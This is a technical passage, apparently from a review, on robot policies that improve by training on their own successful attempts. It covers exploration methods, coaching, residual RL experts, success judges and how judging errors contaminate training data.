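The constants $a$, $b$ and $c$ have separate values for each policy. Under this law, going from 10 successes to 20 helps as much as going from 20 to 40. The fitted $c$ was 0.43 for the stronger policy (95% interval 0.09 to 0.74) and 0.20 for the weaker (0.02 to 0.48). Doubling the number of successes would take a policy from 50% to about 57% at the first value and 53% at the second. But the intervals overlap heavily because the fit uses only five tasks. The experiment shows clearly that better coverage made successes easier to get, but only suggests that it made each one more useful.

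Results on the real robot hint at the same pattern, with twenty trials per test. After training on twenty successes each, only the stronger packing policy completed the task more often. The weaker one kept fumbling grasps and packing the wrong items. Before practice, it had packed a chip bag when told to pack the stuffed yak in 11 of 20 trials. The stronger policy packed an item the instruction did not name in 3 of 20 trials before practice and in none afterwards. Kshitiz and colleagues think the weaker policy relied on accidental features of the scene rather than on the named object. Filtering does little to correct such a habit because it discards the attempts that would expose it.

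Even a large number of successes can fail to improve a policy. *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026) describes a chess-playing robot that was trained on 1,000 demonstrations and then succeeded in 32% of 1,000 attempts of its own. A larger version of the experiment used 10,000 of each, and the robot succeeded 60% of the time. In both cases, adding the successes (about 320 and 6,000) to the demonstrations gave no improvement beyond the noise of the evaluation. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, the success rate also levelled off after an initial rise, even though the number of successes available for training kept growing.

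### Exploring between different ways of doing a task

One reason for such plateaus is that a policy's successes may all be alike. *SIME* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025) measured this on a simulated task in which an arm moves a can into a bin. They trained a policy on 20 demonstrations, then ran ten attempts from each of 1,000 starting states. In 91% of the states, the ten attempts either all succeeded or all failed, so selecting the successes from those states would keep either all ten attempts or none.

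SIME uses a diffusion policy, which begins with random numbers and refines them into a short sequence of actions over a series of denoising steps. An encoding of the camera images guides every step. Despite the random start, the actions come out much the same each time. SIME adds noise to the encoding during the early steps and fades it out towards the end, so that the rough plan changes but the final motion stays precise. In a real cup-stacking task, the robot began grasping the cup sometimes from the left and sometimes from the right. SIME adds this noise only during practice, not during ordinary training or testing.

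With this noise, the share of starting states from which attempts either all succeeded or all failed fell from 91% to 44%, and the share from which all failed fell from 32% to 21%. The average success rate while exploring was 8% lower. Exploration of this kind therefore produces successes from starting states that had none, but loses some from states where the robot already succeeded.

The team then kept only the successes from hard starting states, where fewer than half the attempts worked. This counteracts a problem with filtered data, which tends to under-represent difficult situations. On the can task, the policy's success rate began at 65.8%. Training on all 310 collected trajectories raised it to 70.8%, training on 40 from hard states raised it to 72.9%, and training on 40 chosen at random raised it to 67.2%.

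Simpler kinds of randomness did not help. Adding noise directly to the actions yielded 69 trajectories that passed the same selection, more than SIME's 40, but training on them lowered the success rate to 59.1%. A likely reason is that the policy learned the noise along with the successful behavior. Increasing the randomness of the diffusion process itself gave a success rate of 66.7%.

Across five simulated tasks with camera input, one round of SIME produced an average relative gain of 19.9%, against 11.3% for ordinary attempts with the same selection. In real cup stacking, success rose from 34% to 74%, compared with 48% for ordinary attempts. The method needs no outside source of actions, but someone or something must recreate each starting state several times. A simulator can do this automatically, while on a real robot a person may have to put the cups back.

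### Staying close to known behaviour

Noise in the encoding can also make the arm move erratically, which is a problem for the hardware and for tasks that need precision. In *SOE*, Jin and colleagues measured jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, on three real tasks. SIME's exploration raised jerk by 23% to 54% over the plain policy, while their replacement, SOE, raised it by less than 10%.

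SOE compresses the encoding of the scene into a short code $Z$ of 16 numbers. Training favours codes that carry information about the demonstrated action $A$ and penalises any other information about the observation $O$. In symbols, it maximises

$$I(Z;A)-\beta\, I(Z;O),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. One number in the code might come to represent a cup's horizontal position, for instance. For each observation the network gives a mean and a spread for the code. To explore, the robot draws a code from a widened version of that distribution (twice the spread in most of the simulated tests), turns it back into an ordinary encoding and lets the policy produce actions as usual. Varying the cup's supposed position in this way leads to a reach slightly to one side, not to a random twitch. All this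 happens on a side path whose training leaves the policy's own weights alone, so engineers can switch it off for testing.

The table shows success rates before and after one round of practice. The numbers in brackets are how many attempts each method took to collect its successes.

| Task | Before | Plain policy | SIME | SOE | SOE with a person steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanging a mug | 47% | 38% (77) | 50% (65) | 56% (60) | 66% (53) |
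| Loading a toaster | 56% | 62% (59) | 62% (51) | 75% (36) | 84% (32) |
| Capping a lamp | 50% | 56% (34) | 50% (36) | 69% (30) | 81% (25) |

SIME did not repeat its large gain on cup stacking in these more demanding tasks, and ordinary practice made performance on mug hanging worse. The rates are all consistent with 32 trials each, so gaps of a few percentage points mean little, but SOE beat both alternatives on every task.

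For the last column, a person chose the robot's next motion from several varied options shown on a screen. Jin and colleagues highlight an average relative gain of 50.8%, which includes this help. Without it, the average is about 30%. Steering takes less effort than teleoperation, but it still takes a person's time during collection. Because SOE samples motions close to what the policy learned from demonstrations, it is poorly suited to finding a skill that the policy lacks entirely.

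### Naming the next step

Robots often fail partway through long tasks. *CoachSI* collected 500 simulated kitchen states in which one of two policies had stalled, meaning it had made no progress on any part of the task for 320 steps. When the policy kept going under the same instruction, 97% of continuations made no progress for another 320 steps. When *CoachSI* replaced the instruction with the correct next step, such as turning on a particular burner, the policy completed the next part of the task 4.6 times as often. Paraphrasing the original instruction made no clear difference.

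CoachSI uses this to collect successes. Before each short sequence of actions, a vision-language model uses the camera images to pick the first unfinished step from a prepared list, and the policy carries it out. The team keeps the attempts that complete the whole task and replaces their step-by-step instructions with the original instruction. Training on these examples teaches the policy to go through the steps without being given each one. In this experiment, the policy has one part that predicts future video and another that turns the prediction into actions. Training changes only the video part.

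From the same starting states, the policy succeeded 794 times alone and 694 times with the coach, but a third of the coached successes came from states where the policy alone had failed. To test the effect of those successes, the team trained several copies of the policy with equal budgets. The same human demonstrations made up 80% of every copy's training examples, and only the source of the other 20% varied. The team then tested each copy without a coach in 1,080 episodes set in unseen scenes.

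| Source of the remaining 20% | Success |
|---|---|
| No further training | 47.4% |
| More human demonstrations | 49.4% |
| The policy's own successes | 51.9% |
| Coached successes, coach sees only images | 56.8% |
| Coached successes, coach reads the simulator's state | 59.3% |
| As in the row above, but with the step-by-step instructions left in | 51.7% |

The last row shows that the coached data needs relabelling. With the coach's instructions still attached, it did no better than the policy's own successes. The policy pursued the same overall task throughout, so this relabelling does not mix up different goals. Keeping the coach at test time and skipping the training gave 41.9%, worse than using no coach, because the coach also diverted attempts that would have worked.

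The best result relied on information that a real robot does not have. With images alone, the advantage over the policy's own successes was 4.8 points (95% interval 0.6 to 9.5). Both versions also relied on the list of steps for each task and a simulator that detects success.

*CoachSI* concludes that such policies already have the skills and need only to be told the next step. That seems too strong, because a 4.6-fold rise of 10.5 points took completion from about 3% to 13%, so most continuations still did not finish the next part of the task in the time allowed. Kshitiz and colleagues gave both of their simulated packing policies the correct next step throughout, and the weaker one still succeeded only 2% and 4% of the time on two of the five unfamiliar long tasks. They also had GPT-6.2 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, directly control two arms to take a LEGO structure apart.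 It planned correctly, but its grasps kept missing or slipping, so it finished in only one of nine runs, after 88 minutes.

### Small experts that demonstrate recoveries

When a robot lacks the motion a task requires, reinforcement learning can find it, and a policy can then learn it by imitation. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-step version of this approach called Probe, Learn, Distill (PLD).

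1. The VLA attempts each task until it has 50 successes. These train a critic, a network that estimates how likely an action is to lead to success.
2. With the VLA's weights frozen, a small network learns to add a limited correction to each of its actions. It learns by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and there is one such expert per task.
3. To collect data, the VLA acts alone for a random number of steps, and then the expert takes over and finishes the task.
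4. The VLA trains on the successful recordings by ordinary behaviour cloning. After that it works without the experts.

The handover in step 3 matters because an expert acting alone rarely gets into trouble, so its recordings would not show the VLA how to recover from the mistakes the VLA makes. In a test of handover timing, results improved as the possible handover moved later, up to 60% of the way through the episode, and then declined.

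On LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks, a VLA trained on this data succeeded 87.1% of the time, compared with 81.5% for the same amount of human data and 48.8% for the VLA's own successes. When training covered only a tenth of the tasks, the success rate on the others was 24.4% with this data, 21.4% with human data and 5.6% with the VLA's own successes. Human data still did better on longer tasks that required combining skills.

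Including recoveries in the training data helped on a real cube-lifting task. Policies trained on human demonstrations often pushed the cube into a corner, where the gripper got stuck, and succeeded in 10 of 30 trials. Policies trained on data from an expert that had learned without the VLA's guidance succeeded in 16 of 30. Only the PLD data included the corner, because the VLA had moved there before the expert took over, and the policy trained on that data succeeded in all 30 trials. But on a peg-insertion task, all three kinds of data produced policies that succeeded in 30 of 30 trials.

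PLD needs more setup than the other methods. Xiao and colleagues started the real robot from 200 teleoperated demonstrations and trained a separate classifier for each task to recognise success. Training the experts took up to two hours on the cube and peg tasks, and up to eight hours for each stage of inserting a graphics card into a motherboard. Early in training, the experts' poor corrections can also make the robot perform worse. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) describes a similar system that guards against this by applying a correction only if the critic predicts enough benefit, and otherwise leaving the VLA's action unchanged.

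### Matching the remedy to the shortage

A policy that has never succeeded may lack the skill or may succeed only rarely. After $n$ failures in a row, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about $3/n$, so fifty straight failures still allow a rate of 6%. An easy next test is to type in the correct next step by hand when the policy stalls. If the policy then moves on, a coach is worth building. If it does not, the team probably needs new demonstrations, preferably with disturbances. On three simulated packing tasks with nine or ten objects, the weaker policy of Kshitiz and colleagues failed all 50 trials of each task, while the policy trained on disturbed demonstrations succeeded 9, 5 and 2 times. PLD does not help at this stage because it starts from 50 successes per task, which would take about 2,500 attempts at a success rate of 2%.

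With only a few successes, filtering can start but may not get far. *EndoRSI* (2026) describes an endoscopy robot that completed 2 of 21 insertions. A version that repeatedly learned only from its own successes levelled off at 3 of 21. Another version, which also learned from failed attempts when to stop advancing, reached 17 of 21. Its instructions and control settings also changed, so learning from failures may not explain the whole improvement. For a team that wants to train only on successes, SOE is the lightest option if the policy often comes close to succeeding. PLD suits precise motions that the policy rarely gets right, provided that the robot can practise for hours with a reliable success judge.

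If successes are plentiful but practice has stopped helping, the team can run ten attempts from each of several fixed starting states. Further attempts from a state add little if all ten succeed. If all ten fail, the policy needs exploration, coaching or an expert to take over. The policy can already learn from states with mixed results. In the can task, training on 40 trajectories from such hard starts improved the policy slightly more than training on the full set of 310.

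## Deciding which attempts succeeded

The success judge decides which attempts to keep as training data. A false acceptance adds a failed attempt to that data, and a false rejection discards a successful one, wasting the robot time spent on it. Judges range from exact rules, which work best in simulation, to vision-language models, which can judge any video but make many more mistakes.

### Rules, sensors and people

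A simulator stores the position of every object, so a rule can check the outcome directly with almost no computation, even when no camera shows it. Ghasemipour and colleagues had two simulated arms push a peg into a socket, and counted an attempt as successful if the peg reached the far end. None of the four cameras showed this, so the team used the simulator's position data. But a rule covers only the conditions that someone wrote into it. If it checks only whether a mug is on the shelf, an attempt that also knocks over a vase will pass.

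On a real robot, sensors can help determine whether some attempts succeeded. The gap between the fingers shows whether the gripper is holding something, and a switch at the bottom of a socket can confirm that a peg is fully in. These sensors detect contact, which is hard to see on video, and they take little effort per attempt once installed. However, someone has to set them up for each task, and each checks only one narrow condition. The finger gap, for example, does not show whether the robot has picked up the right object.

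People can judge success by almost any criterion, and an operator in the room can walk round the table or tug on a plug to check. Judging from a recording is harder. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports that one person labelled 200 clips from public robot datasets and found the outcome unclear in 65 of them. Human labelling also requires someone to judge every attempt, which is the main reason to automate it.

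### Predicting how many steps remain

Ghasemipour and colleagues built a judge from the same demonstrations that trained their policy. They started with PaLI, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on two objectives. One was ordinary behaviour cloning. For the other, training draws an observation $o_t$ from a demonstration, together with a goal $g$ that the robot reaches at a later time $t'$. The model learns to predict how many time steps lie between the two:

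$$\mathcal L_{\text{steps}}=-\,\mathbb E\big[\log p(t'-t\mid o_t,g)\big].$$

Training a model to predict how many steps remain until the goal needs no extra labels if the recording ends when the robot reaches the goal. The model gives a probability for each possible number of steps, and the average of that distribution, $d(o,g)$, is its estimate.

The estimate can be used to detect success by counting an attempt as successful when $d(o,g)\le s$ for some very small number of steps $s$. The team found this much more reliable than training the model to output yes or no. One likely reason is that every frame of a demonstration can be used to train the distance estimate, while only the last few frames are examples of success.

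The same estimate yields a reward for every action:

$$r_t=d(o_t,g)-d(o_{t+1},g).$$

If an action brings the estimate down from 40 steps to 37, its reward is 3. If the robot then drops the peg and the estimate jumps to 60, the reward is −23. A frozen copy of the model computes these rewards, so the standard stays fixed while the policy changes. The policy update is REINFORCE, with the loss

$$-c\,R_t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t,g),\qquad R_t=\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma^{\,i-t}r_i .$$

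With a discount $\gamma$ of 0.9, progress made ten steps after an action counts for about a third as much as immediate progress. The constant $c$, set to 0.05, keeps training stable. Failed attempts stay in the data, and a negative $R_t$ makes an action less likely, so the method differs from filtered behaviour cloning. The success detector only ends the attempt, which keeps the data from filling up with steps where the robot is idle after finishing the task. A team that wanted to filter could use the same detector to choose which attempts to keep.

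To see why the reward is well shaped, suppose that each step costs 1 until the robot reaches the goal. The value of a state under the demonstrators' behaviour is then $V^\mu=-d$, and the reward splits into two parts:

$$r_t=(1-\gamma)V^\mu(o_{t+1})+\big[\gamma V^\mu(o_{t+1})-V^\mu(o_t)\big].$$

The bracket is a standard form of reward shaping, which gives feedback at every step without changing which policy is best. The first part is higher in states from which the demonstrators would finish quickly, so it keeps the policy close to situations they handled well.

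On real LanguageTable robots, practice raised success from about 62% to about 87%. One person supervised three or four robots for about 20 hours, resetting them when needed but not labelling anything. Practice added only about 3% to the number of such episodes in the full demonstration dataset. After practice, a policy that started with a fifth of the demonstrations performed much better than one that had cloned four fifths of them. In the simulated peg task, training on 5,000 recorded episodes plus 2,500 practice episodes worked better than training on 10,000 recorded episodes and almost as well as training on 15,000.

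The team then replaced the blocks with a plastic banana, which was not in the robot data used to train the policy or the judge. The banana tends to spin when pushed off-centre. After about eight hours of practice on two robots, the success rate rose from 63% to 85%, and the policy learned to push the banana at its middle or its tips. The judge's pretraining matters here. In simulated block pushing, a judge whose vision and language parts had never been trained together gave worse results with 80% of the demonstrations than PaLI gave with 20%.

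A judge trained on demonstrations can still misclassify failures that don't resemble anything in the demonstrations. The success rate also fell when the team continued practice after it had peaked, and they suspect the cause was over-optimising the shaped reward.

### Adding failures to the judge's training

Two later judges also learn from failures. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) created failed examples from successful recordings by pairing a video with an instruction it does not fulfil or by cutting the video short. They added real failures from policy evaluations and trained two models to grade a finished attempt from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). They compared 22 models on 2,831 human-checked examples covering 14 types of robot. The larger RoboReward model was off by 0.67 grades on average, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5 mini and 0.91 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5,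 a Google robotics model.

An average error does not measure how many failures get a top grade, so the team's test on a real robot arm is more informative. The team trained the arm on two tasks by reinforcement learning, with a person or a model scoring each attempt, and ran 20 test trials per task.

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 5% | 10% |
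| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

With 20 trials per cell, RoboReward's result on the drawer task is hard to tell apart from the human result, but on the monkey task most of the practice was clearly wasted when the weaker judge was used.

In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) used over a million recordings, many of them failures. Progress is hard to score at each moment of a failed attempt, so they also trained their model to pick which of two recordings better fulfils the instruction, which requires no progress score. On 100 real attempts at seven tasks, 70 of them failures, Robometer reached an average F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one number, with 1 as the best). The smaller RoboReward model scored 0.74 and GPT-5 mini 0.33. Robometer did best on moving a banana, at 0.94, and worst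 on folding a towel, at 0.58.

Liang and colleagues also found that RoboReward often gave its top grade when the robot had picked up the wrong object. In one reinforcement learning test, this error ended attempts early and rewarded the wrong behaviour. The resulting policy succeeded 55% of the time, compared with 85% when Robometer graded the attempts. However, Robometer can't detect contact forces or the firmness of a grasp until their effects become visible.

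### General vision-language judges

The easiest option to set up is to show a recording to a general vision-language model and ask whether the robot did what the instruction asked. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 judges, some general and some specialised, on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. The labels came from the original projects, usually from an operator, an evaluator or a simulator rule. The paper reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes a judge accepts and the share of failures it rejects, so guessing gives 50%.

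The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 77%. On assembly tasks such as fitting parts into a board, no judge scored above 60%. All five specialised failure detectors scored below the general models they were built on, two of them by negligible margins. RoboReward 8B scored 62%, against 68% for its base model, so its advantage on its own benchmark did not carry over. Another detector, RoboFAC, had a published accuracy of 81%, but it classified almost every attempt as a failure, and 80% of its original test set were failures.

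Navasardyan and colleagues also reviewed some of the mistakes by hand, mostly those of Gemma-4-31B, the best open model in the test. It usually detected when the robot had moved the wrong object, but it often missed a slipped grasp or jaws that had closed on nothing. It tended to judge doubtful attempts successful. On one failed stacking attempt, its reasoning ended, "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No." When the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, the model described the apple as clearly visible in the bowl. The review was informal and the sample small, but Gemini 3 Flash also accepted many failures, catching 12 of 30 staged kitchen failures in one run and 17 in another.

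More reasoning seems unlikely to fix the errors, because Gemma's wrong answers came with longer reasoning than its right ones. Cropping the video to the region that decides the outcome raised Gemini's average by 2.3 points, correcting 223 verdicts but making 160 correct ones wrong. A majority vote of the three best judges gained about two points but cost roughly three times as much.

RoboJev shows that even strong current models misjudge about one attempt in four or five in unfamiliar settings. Chen fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter model on about 52,600 recordings to estimate the probability of success from ten frames of the main video, plus the last frame from any other camera. On 268 new attempts by a type of robot arm in its training data, the model's balanced accuracy was 95.2%, up from 88.1% before fine-tuning. On 459 attempts from labs and robots outside that data, it was 78.2%, slightly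 below the original model's 79.4%. GPT-6 Astra scored 93.3% and 77.8% on the same two sets, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.9% and 73.9%, though both got only four frames.

The choice of threshold accounts for some of these errors. Robometer ranked Chen's unfamiliar attempts much better than it classified them. It scored only 60% when a probability of 0.5 counted as success, but it gave a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure 82% of the time. RoboJev's probabilities were also less reliable on unfamiliar robots, where they were often too low. Chen recommends using labelled attempts from the new setting to choose the threshold.

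Both benchmarks are easier than real filtering in one respect, because they leave out kinds of attempts that a robot in training produces in large numbers. Navasardyan and colleagues excluded attempts that several sources had graded as partial, suboptimal or nearly complete, and Chen did not score clips that the human labeller found unclear.

### How many failures get through

A judge's accuracy does not by itself determine how clean the training data will be. Let $p$ be the policy's true success rate, $a$ the share of successes that the judge accepts and $f$ the share of failures that it accepts. Out of $N$ attempts it keeps $Npa$ successes and $N(1-p)f$ failures, so the share of failures in the kept data is

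$$C=\frac{(1-p)f}{pa+(1-p)f}.$$

The less often a policy succeeds, the larger the share of failures among the attempts a given judge accepts. If a judge accepts 90% of successes and 10% of failures, and the policy succeeds in 20 of 100 attempts, the judge keeps 18 of the 20 successes and 8 of the 80 failures, so about 31% of the training data are failures. At a success rate of 60%, it keeps 54 successes and 4 failures, and the share of failures drops to 7%. At 2%, the starting success rate on some of the grocery robot's harder simulated tasks, 84% of the kept data would be failures.

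The table applies the formula to some of the measured accuracies, assuming that each judge is equally accurate on successes and failures. For a judge that more often mistakes failures for successes than the reverse, the real figures would be worse.

| Judge | Balanced accuracy | Failures in kept data at 20% success | At 60% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge, keep everything | – | 80% | 40% |
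| RoboJev, familiar robot | 95.2% | 17% | 3% |
| RoboJev, unfamiliar labs | 78.2% | 53% | 16% |
| Best in FailBench, all tasks | 77% | 54% | 17% |
| Best in FailBench, assembly | 60% | 73% | 31% |

How much this contamination hurts depends on which failures the judge accepts. In the earlier bottle example, where pinching the cap is the worst of three grips, one ideal round with perfect labels raises success from 38% to 48.4%. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of successes and 10% of failures whatever the grip. The accepted attempts still favour the better grips, and success rises to 45.8%. Now suppose the camera cannot show a pinched cap slipping, so the judge accepts 60% of failed pinches. Imitating the accepted attempts then lowers success to 37.3%. Random errors slow learning, but errors that favour one bad way of doing the task can reverse it. Video judges' weakness at judging contact leads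 to errors of this second kind.

An experiment by Liang and colleagues suggests that such contamination matters in practice. For each of two tasks, they used several methods to pick 100 relevant segments from unlabelled recordings, then fine-tuned a VLA on each selection. Fine-tuning on Robometer's selections gave success rates about 4.5 times as high as fine-tuning on the best alternative's. The other methods also often found segments of the right task, but more of these showed failed or clumsy attempts.

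### What a stricter threshold costs

If the judge gives each attempt a score, a team can keep only the highest-scoring ones. Suppose a stricter threshold lowers the share of failures accepted from 10% to 2% and the share of successes accepted from 90% to 60%. If 20% of all attempts actually succeed, failures drop from 31% of the kept data to 12%. If 60% succeed, failures drop from 7% to 2%, a much smaller gain.

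The general reason is clearer in terms of odds. The ratio of failures to successes in the kept data is

$$\frac{C}{1-C}=\frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{f}{a}.$$

The first factor, the ratio of failures to successes, depends only on the policy and shrinks as the policy improves, from 4 at 20% success to 0.67 at 60%. The second, $f/a$, depends only on the judge and its threshold. A small proportional change in $f/a$ changes $C$ by $C(1-C)$ times that amount, where $C(1-C)$ is 0.21 at 20% success and 0.06 at 60%. The same small tightening of the threshold therefore removes over three times as much contamination at 20% success as at 60%. To keep failures below 5% of the accepted attempts while accepting 90% of successes, the judge can accept at most about 7% of failures at 60% success, but only 1.2% at 20%.

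A strict threshold also adds the most robot time early on, when the policy succeeds less often. To keep twenty real successes, a policy that succeeds 20% of the time needs about 111 attempts with the lenient threshold and 167 with the strict one. At a 60% success rate, it needs about 37 and 56.

The strict threshold may also discard unusual successes more often than ordinary ones, which is harder to notice. A judge trained on smooth demonstrations may give a low score to a clumsy success, such as the grocery robot's recovery of a dropped jar, even though such recoveries may be the most useful examples. Suppose one success in ten is unusual, and the threshold accepts 65% of ordinary successes but only 15% of unusual ones. It still accepts 60% of successes overall, but only 2.5% of those it keeps are unusual.

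If someone has time to check the attempts that pass, a lenient threshold avoids much of this trade-off. In the 20% example, they would watch 26 recordings instead of 100 and remove the 8 failures, leaving 18 successes. This works only if the recordings show the outcome clearly, and it cannot recover successes that the judge has already rejected.

A team needs to measure $a$ and $f$ on its own robot, and small samples give imprecise estimates. If a judge accepts 10 of 100 hand-labelled failures, the 95% interval for $f$ runs from about 5.5% to 17%. If the policy succeeds 20% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of successes, from a fifth to over two fifths of the kept data could be failures. The rates can also shift as the policy changes, so a measurement from the first round may not hold in later ones.

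## Updating the policy on the successes

How the team trains on the attempts that the success judge picked affects how fast the policy improves and how much it forgets. This listing shows one cautious version of the update.

```
base   = pretrained policy
policy = fine_tune(base, demonstrations)
own    = []                            # successes from all rounds

repeat:
    attempts = run(policy, practice_tasks)
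    own      = own + [a for a in attempts if judge(a) == "success"]
    old      = demonstrations + base policy's attempts at other tasks
    saved    = fine_tune(base, half from own, half from old)
    best     = the saved checkpoint with most successes in a short test
    if best beats policy in fresh trials:
        policy = best
    else:
        stop
```

### Which recordings to train on

The simplest approach is to train on each successful attempt from start to end, mistakes included. In *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) remove the mistakes first. A general-purpose AI agent plans the task and moves the arm through free space, and a VLA takes over to handle objects. Successful attempts still contain failed grasps and repeated small adjustments, which a language model marks for removal. Cutting these out of the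 recording would leave sudden jumps in the arm's position, so the agent repeats the task in the same simulated scene, following only the useful steps. The team keeps the new recording if the task succeeds and the gripper never closes on empty space.

A policy trained on these cleaned recordings performed about as well as one trained on expert demonstrations. Fang and colleagues trained one policy on 30 cleaned recordings for each of 50 tasks and another on the same number of expert demonstrations, then tested both without the agent. The first succeeded 55.4% of the time and the second 55.8%. But cleaning removes examples of recovering from mistakes, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge. It also requires restoring each scene exactly, which is easy in a simulator but laborious on a real table.

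The team also has to choose between training on the latest successes and training on all those collected so far. In the ideal case, using only the latest improves the policy faster. In the bottle example, training only on the successes from a second round of 1,000 attempts raises the success rate from 48.4% to 57.2%. Adding the 380 successes from the first round would raise it only to 53.3%, because the older successes include more of the weaker grips. But a real round may yield too few successes to train on alone. Bousmalis and colleagues, Fang and colleagues, and *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* all train on old and new data together.

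### Which weights to start from, and when to stop

The starting weights affect the result because fine-tuning stops well before the dataset alone would determine it, as it would with unlimited training and a sufficiently flexible model. Continuing from the latest weights takes few updates, which suits a robot that learns after every success, but any damage from one round carries over into the next. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* restarts every round from the pretrained model and reports that this was useful for avoiding drift, though it suggests that continuing from the latest model might also work. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which trains humanoid robots for shops, restarts in the same way for the same reason. A team that restarts has to keep the data from earlier successes, since the new policy would otherwise lose what the robot learned from them.

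Another choice is whether to train all the weights or a small adapter. The usual adapter, called LoRA, freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction made of two thin matrices, so that a layer computes

$$h = Wx + BAx.$$

If $W$ has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, and $B$ and $A$ have an inner dimension of 8, training changes about 33,000 numbers instead of 4.2 million. In *FBC*, Wei, Duong and Min used adapters with this inner dimension to train $\pi_{0.5}$ on 251 successes from 900 simulated attempts. Training took two to three hours on one GPU. The success rate rose from 27.6% to 29.3% over 900 test trials, a difference that chance could easily explain. On the 24 tasks where the original policy sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, the rate rose from 39.2% to 48.0%.

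A policy works with observations and actions rescaled using their average and spread in its original training data. Wei and colleagues also found that performance dropped substantially when they recalculated these statistics from the successes. The successes vary less than the original data, so the same network output would now produce a different movement. They solved the problem by keeping the original statistics.

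The training loss does not show when to stop, because it can keep falling while the robot gets worse at the task. When Bousmalis and colleagues fine-tuned their model on a real task, they saved a checkpoint every 5,000 steps and ran each one for 25 episodes. They then ran the best one for another 100 episodes to measure its performance. The second test matters because the best of many noisy scores is usually higher than that checkpoint's true success rate. If ten checkpoints all had a true success rate of 60%, the best score over 25 episodes would average about 75%.

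### RoboCat

RoboCat, which Bousmalis and colleagues built in 2023, is a single model that controls several types of robot arm. It takes its instructions as pictures of the finished task, such as an apple in a bowl, instead of sentences. It went through a five-step cycle of learning new tasks, practising them and retraining.

1. Operators recorded 100 to 1,000 demonstrations of each new task by teleoperation.
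2. The team fine-tuned the general model on one task at a time, which produced a specialist for each. A specialist may lose other skills, but it only has to collect data for its own task.
3. The specialists practised on real robots. To avoid resetting the scene by hand, the team alternated tasks that undo each other, such as putting an object in and taking it out. Classifiers trained on human labels judged success.
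4. The team attached a goal picture to every attempt. A failed attempt got its own last camera image, so it became an example of reaching that outcome. For a success, the goal could also be the last image of another success at the same task.
5. The team added the demonstrations and all these attempts to the earlier data and trained a new general model on everything.

A smaller experiment isolated the effect of the robot's own data. Two models learned from the same earlier tasks and from 500 demonstrations of four new ones: lifting an apple, a banana or a peach, and stacking a blue object on a green one. One model also trained on the specialists' attempts, and it did better on all four new tasks. Adding practice data therefore worked better than using the demonstrations alone, though it took extra robot time. The team demonstrated only one cycle, so the experiment does not show whether repeating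 it keeps helping.

The full-size model learned from specialist data on eleven new tasks, and mostly matched or beat the agents that had collected the data. Its training set had also grown in other ways, so the results can't be attributed to practice alone. Combining everything in one model may have reduced its skill somewhat. On the blue-on-green stacking task, the final general model succeeded 45% of the time, whereas a specialist fine-tuned from an earlier model on 500 demonstrations had reached 88%.

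Some later systems don't need demonstrations of each new task, and many take instructions in words. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* also uses failures without changing the goal. The method estimates whether each action improved the robot's prospects and adds "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the policy's input. During deployment, it uses the positive label so that the policy produces actions of that kind.

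### Turning a failed attempt into a useful example

RoboCat's fourth step is hindsight relabelling, the procedure that Eysenbach and colleagues criticised. When goals are pictures, the recording of a failed attempt already contains a picture of what the attempt achieved, so nobody has to describe it.

*Autonomous Improvement of Instruction Following Skills via Foundation Models* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea in SOAR, a system that needs no demonstrations of the tasks it practises. A vision-language model looks at the table and picks a feasible task from a prepared list, favouring tasks the robot has tried less often. An image-editing model then draws what the scene should look like a little later. The policy works towards that picture for 20 steps before the image-editing model draws the next one, for five pictures in total. The vision-language model then judges whether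 the robot completed the task.

SOAR keeps the attempts that the judge accepts, but trains the policy on goals it actually reached. For an observation $o_t$ and action $a_t$, training picks an image from a few steps later in the same recording and minimises

$$-\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t,\; g=o_{t+k}),$$

where $k$ is a random number of steps from 0 to 12, or at most 2.4 seconds. The image-editing model stays unchanged. It already connects words to pictures, so practice only has to improve how the robot moves from one picture to the next.

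Relabelling makes this training much less sensitive to mistakes by the judge. Zhou and colleagues checked 546 attempts by hand and found that the judge had accepted every real success, but only 63% of the attempts it accepted were successes. In ordinary filtered behaviour cloning, 37% of the data would therefore have been failures labelled with the wrong instruction. In SOAR, the goal picture is correct even for those attempts. The short time to the goal should also limit the averaging problem that Eysenbach and colleagues identified, because fewer motions connect two images a couple of seconds apart.

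Five robot arms practised in ten scenes for about 120 robot-hours in total. The team trained a separate policy for each scene, and the average success rate rose from 28% to 57%. In a smaller comparison on six tasks, they also trained policies directly on the language instructions.

| Training data | SOAR | Policy trained on instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original data only | 33% | 0% |
| With practice in the same scene | 58% | 32% |
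| With practice in all ten scenes | 65% | 28% |

The table supports a weaker claim than Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that SOAR uses practice data much more effectively. Practice in the same scene added 25 points for SOAR and 32 for the other policy, so SOAR's lead came from its higher starting rate. Practice in other scenes helped only SOAR, as one would expect if relabelling works better with mixed data. But the rates look like averages of ten trials per task, which is too few to establish a difference of seven points.

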